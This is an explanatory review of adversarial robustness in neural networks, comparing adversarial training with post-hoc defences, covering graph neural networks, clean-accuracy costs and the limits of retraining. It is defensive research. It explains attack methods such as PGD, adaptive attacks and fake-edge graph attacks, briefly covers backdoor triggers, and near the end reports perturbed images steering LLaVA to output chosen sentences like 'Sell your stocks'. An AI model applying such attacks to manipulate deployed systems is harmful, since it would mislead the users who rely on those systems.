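# Making neural networks robust during training or after it: clean accuracy, cost and the case of graph neural networks

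## What is the difference between robustness from training and robustness added afterwards?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Neural networks have little of it by default. Altering a photograph too slightly for a person to see can make an ordinary image classifier label a cat as a truck, and networks that handle sound, text, malware or graphs have the same weakness. A training-time defence changes how researchers build and train a network, so that its finished weights resist manipulation. A post-hoc defence leaves the weights of an already trained network unchanged and puts something around it, such as a filter that cleans each input. The network inside a post-hoc defence is called a frozen model. Post-hoc defences appeal to people who have a working model and cannot, or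 would rather not, train it again.

An attacker can manipulate the inputs of a finished model (evasion) or the data before training (poisoning). Most work on post-hoc defences concerns evasion.

### How researchers measure robustness

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f the classifier. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call a vector δ a successful adversarial perturbation if f assigns x + δ to a class other than y and δ lies within a fixed set of allowed changes. The size of that set is the perturbation budget. For small images the usual set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, which lets the attacker alter every pixel but move no colour value by more than 8 of its 255 steps. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual radius is 4/255. Researchers choose these limits so that a person looking at the altered picture should still give it the same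 label.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, a common image network called WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training. The top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

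The loss in clean accuracy from a defence is the undefended model's clean accuracy minus the defended model's, and the comparison is most meaningful when the two share an architecture. The difference between 94.78 and 93.68 doesn't show that robustness lowers clean accuracy by about one point, because the top entry is a much larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that papers on robustness almost never report the undefended model's clean accuracy.

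Measured robust accuracy is also biased upward. Computing it exactly would require checking every allowed perturbation, which is NP-hard for ℓ∞ balls and similar sets, even for networks with a single layer. Attacks can miss perturbations that change a correct answer, so every measured figure is an upper bound. For example, a leaderboard network with an unusual activation function, k-winners-take-all, scores 18.50% on the standard test but 7.40% when the attack restarts its search more often. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer, is a lower bound and often a very low one.

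Most attacks on images descend from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. The attacker computes how the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, changes with each pixel. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the loss, any pixel that has left the allowed ball returns to its edge, and the procedure repeats:

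xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and Π for the return to the ball. The same procedure drives adversarial training, the leading training-time defence. The trainer looks for weights that minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each training image, which Mądry and colleagues write as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

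The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness, such as the scale of its output scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a published CIFAR-10 model and divided its output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. Before the division, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD was useless. Afterwards, it worked far better. They developed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that survived the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, the third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients. In tests on more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack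 gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two models. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, and RobustBench uses it to rank models.

A minimum test is not enough, because it ignores how a particular defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried their own adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. A transfer attack is a much weaker test, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, usually an undefended one, and reuses it on the defended one. Real attackers often have to work this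 way, but a defence that stops transfer attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

Robustness from training is easier to compare across models than robustness added afterwards. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict their leaderboard to models that have useful gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while they classify, because standard attacks are unreliable on other models. Adversarially trained networks easily meet these conditions. Many post-hoc defences fail at least one, so they have no common leaderboard and each needs its own evaluation.

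### Graph neural networks and the edge budget

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and each round of combining is called a message-passing step. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced a widely used type, the graph convolutional network (GCN). For each node i, a GCN adds up the features of i and its neighbours, weighting those of each node j by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one for the node itself. It then multiplies the sum by a learned weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function.

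Suppose papers A and B are linked by a citation and paper C has no links. Each paper has one feature, which is positive if its vocabulary suggests biology and negative if it suggests physics. The feature is 0 for A, +1 for B and −2 for C. The example omits the learned weights and the nonlinear function. A and B both have d = 2, so every multiplier in their updates is 1/2, and after one step A's value is 0/2 + 1/2 = 0.5, which means biology. An attacker then adds a fake citation between A and C. This raises A's d to 3 and C's to 2, so A's value after one step becomes 0/3 + 1/√6 − 2/√6, or about −0.41. A's text is unchanged, but the network now classifies it as physics. After two steps, the fake citation also lowers B's value from 0.5 to about 0.08, although the attacker changed neither B's text nor its links.

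Most research on robust GNNs studies node classification, in which the network sees the labels of a few nodes in one large graph and has to predict the rest. Cora, a standard test case, is a graph of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, joined by 5,429 citation links. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per subject. Their training graph also included the test papers without their labels, which makes the setting transductive. In the inductive setting, the network does not see the test nodes during training.

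Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, were the first to study adversarial attacks on graph neural networks. They distinguished the target, the node whose label the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change how another account is classified. Their attack budget counted altered features and altered edges together. Later work mostly counts edges, and lets the attacker flip at most Δ of them, where a flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, allow flips equal to 5% of all edges, which would be about 271 on Cora, when the attacker targets predictions for the whole test set after training. Against a single node, they allow as many flips as the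 node has edges.

These budgets are harder to justify than 8/255, because people can't tell by looking whether a graph with thousands of nodes still means the same thing. Zügner and colleagues therefore also required the manipulated graph to keep a similar distribution of edges per node. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) cites an analysis of synthetic graphs in which changing more edges than a node has was almost always noticeable. A single-node budget of 100% is at that limit, so some successful attacks at this strength may have changed the correct answer.

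### What each defence changes, and what access it needs

Defences can be ordered by how much of the model they alter, starting with those that change the architecture. The GNN defence Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted average in each message-passing step with a smoothed median. In the example above, the three values that reach A after the attack are 0, +1 and −2. Their plain average is −0.33 and their median is 0, and the median would stay at 0 if C's feature were −200. The next group changes the training objective or the training data, and adversarial training is the main case. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model for a while. Because this changes the weights, it counts here as a training-time defence, although it is often treated as an add-on.

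Defences added after training leave the weights unchanged. Some alter activations, the intermediate values inside the network. MeanSparse, which appears on the RobustBench leaderboard, does this by inserting an extra operator into a trained image classifier. Others work on the outputs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (2024) introduced RobustCRF, which corrects a GNN's prediction using the model's predictions on similar graphs. According to the thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), RobustCRF calls the model L^K times, where L is the number of sampled graphs and K the number of iterations, so ten samples and two iterations would mean a hundred calls.

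The defences furthest from training change only the inputs. Purification alters an input to remove a manipulation before it reaches the frozen model. Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge between two nodes whose features overlap too little. It would probably have deleted the fake citation between A and C, but it would also delete a genuine citation between a biology paper and a physics paper.

| What the defence changes | Example | Access the defender needs | Kind |
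|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Soft median instead of an average in a GNN | Training data and the means to train a new model | Training-time |
| Training objective or data | Adversarial training | Training data, weights, gradients for both weights and inputs | Training-time |
| Existing weights | Fine-tuning on perturbed inputs | Weights, gradients and some labelled data, though perhaps not the original training set | Training-time |
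| Activations | MeanSparse | The inside of the model, and usually sample data to set the operator | Post-hoc |
| Outputs | Randomised smoothing, RobustCRF | Queries only, but many for each prediction | Post-hoc |
| Inputs | Edge filter, learned purifier | Nothing from the model for a fixed rule; data for a learned purifier; gradients if the cleaning step optimises through the classifier | Post-hoc |

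Someone who rents a model through an online service and sees only its answers can use only the methods in the last two rows of the table. The table doesn't show when the extra computation happens. Adversarial training needs a lot of it once, during training, whereas a wrapper adds some to every prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed nine image defences that adapt the input or the model during inference and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long as the model alone.

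When a wrapper is added to a trained classifier, the two are tested as one model. If p is a purifier and f the frozen classifier, the defended model is f(p(x)). Its clean accuracy can fall because p damages clean inputs. An adaptive attacker searches for a perturbation that defeats p and f together, while an attack computed on f alone is only a transfer attack.

### Where the border blurs

A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, but the purifier itself may need training. Seven of the nine defences in the 2022 study depend on an auxiliary network, and some designers trained this network jointly with the classifier, so the classifier was not really frozen. On graphs, the learned purifier GPR-GAE, from *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), attaches to an ordinary GNN but needs its own training. "Post-hoc" therefore means that nobody retrains the classifier,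 but the defender may still need training data and a training budget.

Researchers also often add wrappers to models that are already robust. The strongest MeanSparse entry on the leaderboard starts from an adversarially trained network. MixedNUTS, which its title calls "training-free", combines an ordinary classifier with one made robust by training with 50 million synthetic images. Most of the robustness in such a system may come from the model inside, so the useful figure is the gain over that model without the wrapper. Croce, Gowal and colleagues report robustness with and without the wrapper for each of the nine defences.

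### Why evasion is the main subject

A purifier helps against evasion because the frozen model is sound and only the input has been corrupted. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the model learns a faulty function by fitting it. Cleaning the inputs does not fix this model, which gives wrong answers even on correct inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists remedies for poisoning that mostly act on the data or the weights: removing suspicious samples before training, changing the training algorithm, or pruning, retraining or fine-tuning the damaged model.

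Backdoors are a partial exception. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker has to manipulate the test input as well. A filter that happened to destroy the trigger could stop the attack, though the backdoor would remain in the model's weights. When poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, there is no trigger for a filter to remove.

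The line between training and deployment is less clear for graphs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) classes an attack as poisoning if it happens before training and evasion if it happens after. In the transductive setting, however, the test nodes are part of the training graph, so Zügner and colleagues argue that attacking them is also a kind of poisoning. They consider it unrealistic to assume fixed weights, because the owner would train the model on the manipulated graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues accordingly associate evasion mainly with inductive learning. On graphs, a post-hoc defence most naturally suits a GNN that was trained once and now runs on accounts or links that did not exist during training.

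## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost, and why?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On standard image benchmarks, adversarially trained networks are on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean data than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that the data itself can make accuracy and robustness conflict, which would also limit defences built around frozen models. Others blame a shortage of training data or a flawed training objective, which better methods could repair.

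### Adversarial training and the TRADES loss

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each training image. For each batch, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, and the trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, PGD typically takes ten steps of 2/255 and stays within 8/255 of the original image. Each batch needs fresh perturbations because those found for the old weights may not work after the update.

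Every PGD step requires its own gradient computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the slowdown at more than tenfold in typical cases. Training with a single attack step takes much less computation but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD falls to almost 0% within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, link this to the fixed step size, which teaches the network to resist perturbations of that size but leaves it vulnerable to others. Their method varies the step size during training.

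Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with several budgets. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 89.64% with a budget of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. At 8/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.93%. Using clean images for half of every batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

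TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, makes this exchange adjustable. It starts from a simple identity. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the network already misclassifies it or because the network is right but the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push it across. Robust error is therefore the sum of the ordinary error and what Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error. If a network misclassifies 10% of clean images and an attacker can flip another 35%, its robust error is 45%. TRADES has a separate term for each part:

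min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the image x, and x′ ranges over the allowed perturbations of x. The first term measures errors on clean images. The second measures how much the output changes when the image is perturbed, and it doesn't involve the correct label. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. With β near 0, TRADES is close to ordinary training. With a very large β, the easiest way to reduce the total is to give nearly the same output for every image, which makes the network stable but useless for classification.

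Zhang and colleagues varied the TRADES parameter β for a small CIFAR-10 network and attacked each version with 20-step PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. A larger CIFAR-10 network had 95.29% clean accuracy without a defence and 84.92% after TRADES training with β = 6.

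### The cost across 186 models

Bunzel made such before-and-after comparisons for the whole RobustBench leaderboard, which then held 186 models in four tracks, each a combination of dataset and perturbation budget. The benchmark, VanillaBench, compares each robust model with several undefended ones, including the best and the median model on public accuracy rankings and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The best undefended model often has a different, stronger architecture. Where no published accuracy existed for the exact architecture, Bunzel used the accuracy of a closely related one.

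The table shows the mean drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The undefended models in the last two columns were trained without extra data.

| Track | Models | Against the same or nearest architecture | Exact architecture matches only | Ten most robust models, against the best undefended model | Ten most robust models, against the median undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 5.85 | 5.05 |
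| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 21.21 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 13.06 | 4.56 |

An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, and a budget of 0.5 is a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has tiny images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and robust training lowers clean accuracy more than twice as much on CIFAR-100.

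None of the 184 robust models with an architecture match had a clean accuracy more than 0.4 points above that of its undefended counterpart, and most fell well below it. On the main CIFAR-10 track, robust models were between 0.11 and 15.76 points less accurate on clean data than undefended models with a matched architecture. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024, and on ImageNet it rose from 60.25% to 77.35% over the same years.

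The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track average 93.65% clean accuracy. VanillaBench gives undefended accuracies of 95.34% and 96.00% for the WideResNets common on this track, so the most robust models may lose only about 2 points. This comparison favours the robust models, because some had far more training data than the undefended ones. Some also don't rely on robust training alone. Bunzel counts all 186 models as adversarially trained, but the leaderboard includes MeanSparse and MixedNUTS, which add a defence after training.

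Other weaknesses of VanillaBench affect the numbers by a point or more:

- Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 use a related architecture instead of the exact one. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where the exact matches give a cost 3.5 points lower than the full set.
- The undefended accuracies come from different publications. VanillaBench uses 96.00% for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary network of this type at 94.78%.
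- For ImageNet, Bunzel chose undefended models trained with an older recipe over versions with an improved recipe, which probably understates the cost against a current network.
- The newest robust model dates from 2024.

Some captions in the paper also contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables agree with the RobustBench leaderboard, so they are more reliable.

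### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Their example is an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

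Suppose p is 0.95, d is 400 and η is 0.2. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 58% of the time. The average of all 400 has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1/√400 = 0.05, so it has the wrong sign only if it is more than four standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that returns the sign of this average has more than 99.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

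An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can subtract 0.4y from each weak feature, moving its mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. The average then has the wrong sign in more than 99.9% of cases, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

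The attack needs a smaller perturbation as the number of weak features grows. With 40,000 weak features of mean 0.02, the averaging classifier is just as accurate, but a perturbation of 0.04 defeats it. Images have thousands of pixel values, so the example is more relevant to them than the 0.4 figure suggests.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, on this task, an ordinary support vector machine (a linear classifier) reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same classifier removes all weight from the weak features and gives 95% clean and robust accuracy.

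Their main theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker may change each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

The factor p/(1 − p) is 19 when p = 0.95, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features point to different labels. These conflicts occur on 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are almost always right, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell from the input whether it was attacked, so it must treat both cases the same way. Following the strong feature in one fifth of conflicts lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and raises robust accuracy by 19, while following it in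 all of them lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by 95.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They trained an ordinary linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, starting with the few pixels that correlate best with the label and gradually adding others. Clean accuracy rose with each addition and robust accuracy fell. This supports the mechanism for a simple model on easy images, but it doesn't show that the features behind the last few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet are fragile in the same way.

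### Why the bound also covers frozen models

Tsipras and colleagues wrote about training, but their proof holds for any rule that assigns a label to each input, however that rule was produced. The bound therefore also applies to post-hoc defences, such as putting a purifier in front of a frozen network or using a wrapper to correct its activations or outputs.

Keeping the classifier secret doesn't help the defender here, because the attacker in the proof needs only the correct label and shifts every weak feature by the same amount, whatever the classifier. A wrapper that adds randomness faces the same limit, because the proof works with the probability of each answer.

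A purifier fails on this task because it cannot tell attacked inputs from clean ones. For example, an attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature has weak features that follow exactly the distribution of the other class, so it looks like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A purifier could instead reset the weak features of every input to agree with the strong one. With the averaging classifier behind it, the system would then have 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, the same as after adversarial training. The designer would also have to learn from data which feature is strong, so some of the learning would move from the classifier to the purifier.

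The theorem assumes that every input gets a label, so it doesn't cover a wrapper that may refuse to answer. Refusing wouldn't avoid the problem, though, because a wrapper that refused all inputs with conflicting features would reject 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked ones.

The bound matters in practice only if real data resemble the artificial task, and several groups have argued that images do not.

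### Are image classes too close together?

Accuracy and robustness can conflict when different classes lie closer together than the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points on a line divided into strips as wide as the budget, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify any point by moving that point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

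Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close real image classes are to each other. For every image in four datasets, they computed the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. To turn one image of this closest pair into the other, an attacker would need almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after removing three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

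They then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose that any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, the classifier divides the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class by r, and it returns the class with the smallest value. For a clean input, this value is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the input by up to r changes each value by at most 1, so the correct class has at most 1 and the others have at least 1. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

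Yang and colleagues therefore reject the artificial task as a model of images. Its classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions extend without limit. The theorem also requires a budget of at least the distance between the class means, whereas image budgets are much smaller than the distances Yang and colleagues measured. If they are right, the bound restricts neither robust training nor wrappers on these datasets.

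The theorem of Yang and colleagues shows only that an accurate and robust classifier exists, not how to find one. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the full distribution of images. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe their accuracy to fragile features and lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

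Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is generalising to images outside the training set. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Against ten-step PGD, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.51% of the test images.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. With TRADES and β = 6, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed clean accuracy, which stayed about 9 points below that of an ordinary network. On SVHN, one combination of robust training and dropout reached 55.22% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy within 1.5 points of the best ordinary network's.

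### Would more data remove the cost?

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how robust training can lower accuracy even when a perfect solution exists and every perturbed training example has a correct label. Its smallest example is a linear function of three inputs with unknown weights. If the true weights are 1, 0 and some number c, a single training point, (0, 0, 1), determines only c. The usual procedure picks the smallest weights that fit this point, which are 0, 0 and c. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, changes the chosen weights to ½, ½ and c.

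The extra point halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second, which was correct before. Predictions get worse on average if the mean square of the second input is more than three times that of the first. Enough additional points would correct all three weights and remove the problem.

Raghunathan and colleagues similarly found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the set grew. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks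 to zero. For perturbations large enough to change the correct answer, the drop remains.

They also tested a remedy called robust self-training. A network trained in the ordinary way labels a large number of unlabelled images, and a second network then undergoes robust training on both the original and the newly labelled images. They used 500,000 unlabelled images with WideResNet-28-10 and measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD:

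| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which no change of β did in the earlier sweep by Zhang and colleagues. They cut the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 to 3.4 points. But ordinary training also benefits from extra images, and the loss is 4.6 points when the ordinary network gets the same ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss entirely for linear regression, assuming unlimited unlabelled data, but the experiment on neural networks shows only a large reduction.

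The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. It persists for the small pixel changes that most of the literature studies. But when Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy on the worst rotated or shifted versions rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. A slightly rotated photograph is still a plausible photograph, so this training resembles ordinary data augmentation.

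### Is the training objective wrong?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the objective of adversarial training. Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered version, still most likely a cat, shows one with probability 0.6. Adversarial training pushes the network to output 0.9 for both. It would therefore push even a network that gave the true probabilities towards predictions that vary too little from one image to the next.

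Their alternative, called SCORE, compares the network's output on each altered image with the true probability for that altered image. A perfectly accurate model is then also perfectly robust by definition. The most likely label stays the same across the allowed perturbations, so the usual measure of robust accuracy doesn't change.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Pang and colleagues derived a practical substitute. They replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between two sets of probabilities, with the squared difference. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this change and a limit on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a million synthetic images, WideResNet-28-10 and β = 3, they reached 88.61% clean accuracy, compared with 85.97% for the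 earlier method they built on. Robust accuracy was about 61% for both.

An improvement of 2 to 3 points at no extra computation is useful, but it is less than half of the remaining gap to an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Pang and colleagues write that an "empirical trade-off still exists" and attribute it to a lack of training data. Their results are also some evidence against a fixed rate of trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With the synthetic images, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy unchanged at just under 61%.

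### Which explanation the recent evidence favours

Papers from 2026 still treat a loss of clean accuracy as a normal consequence of robust training. Teymourian and colleagues call the trade-off known, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) says that adversarial training always improves robustness at the expense of accuracy. "Always" is too strong, given the results on rotations and on small training sets, but VanillaBench confirms that the loss is nearly universal for pixel perturbations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Neither a better objective nor a standard technique such as dropout has removed it.

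The evidence suggests that this loss of clean accuracy persists more because of a lack of data than because it is inevitable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes, much as Yang and colleagues do, that robust classifiers exist but ones that generalise well are hard to train, and that the amount of training data is central. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists unlabelled data among the methods that improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The VanillaBench figures fit this account. Robust training loses more than twice as much clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images but ten times as many per class.

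None of this is a controlled test, because CIFAR-100 is also a harder problem and the best recent models combine more data with larger networks. Nobody has shown that enough images would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe could still explain part of the remaining loss, particularly on data whose classes overlap more than those of curated photographs.

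If robust training loses clean accuracy mainly because of a lack of data, the theoretical bound probably doesn't limit defences around frozen image classifiers at the usual perturbation budgets. A learned purifier also has to generalise to new images, and it can use the same additional images as robust training.

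## When is retraining infeasible or not worth its price?

Besides lowering clean accuracy, robust training requires access to a model's weights, suitable training data and a lot of computation. People who add defences to frozen models usually cite these requirements. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, for example, argues that most defences for GNNs don't suit the pre-trained models that practitioners now usually use, because they require retraining. Some of these obstacles make retraining impossible, at least for a particular person. Others only make it computationally demanding, and can often be overcome with adversarial fine-tuning, a form of retraining that takes less computation.

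### Missing weights and missing data

Someone who uses a model through an online service can't retrain it, because only the provider has the weights. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) mention in *Robust CLIP* that manipulated images have fooled even commercial systems such as Google's chatbot Bard. A company with a product built on Bard could have filtered images before sending them, but only Google could have changed the model.

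Private training data does not necessarily rule out retraining, because public data can take its place. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with descriptions, learned from 400 million image-text pairs that are not public. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a million pairs sampled from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, to make CLIP more robust. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a new CLIP-type model from scratch on another public collection, DataComp-1B.

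Some training data would be hard to replace, such as patient records that a hospital had to delete. Robust training also seems to need more data than ordinary training, so a small substitute dataset may not be enough.

### Shared models, validation and deadlines

Many systems contain a pre-trained component that their builders never alter. For example, PaliGemma answers questions about images using a frozen image encoder called SigLIP. *Dithering Defense* (2026), which proposes an input filter, argues that adversarial training of this encoder would require retraining the whole system. The language part was trained on the encoder's existing outputs, which adversarial training would change.

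This is true of ordinary adversarial training, but Schlarmann and colleagues avoid the problem with FARE, a method that trains the encoder to resist perturbations while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They put a CLIP encoder trained this way into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which were built around the frozen original, without retraining either system. They then tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", using 25 images for each. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded against the original encoder and never against the encoder that FARE had trained with the same budget.

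However, LLaVA's average score on clean captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0. This drop affects everyone who uses the robust encoder, including people whose images no attacker can alter. With an encoder trained on a perturbation budget of 2/255, the average was 71.1, but the same attack succeeded in 2% of cases.

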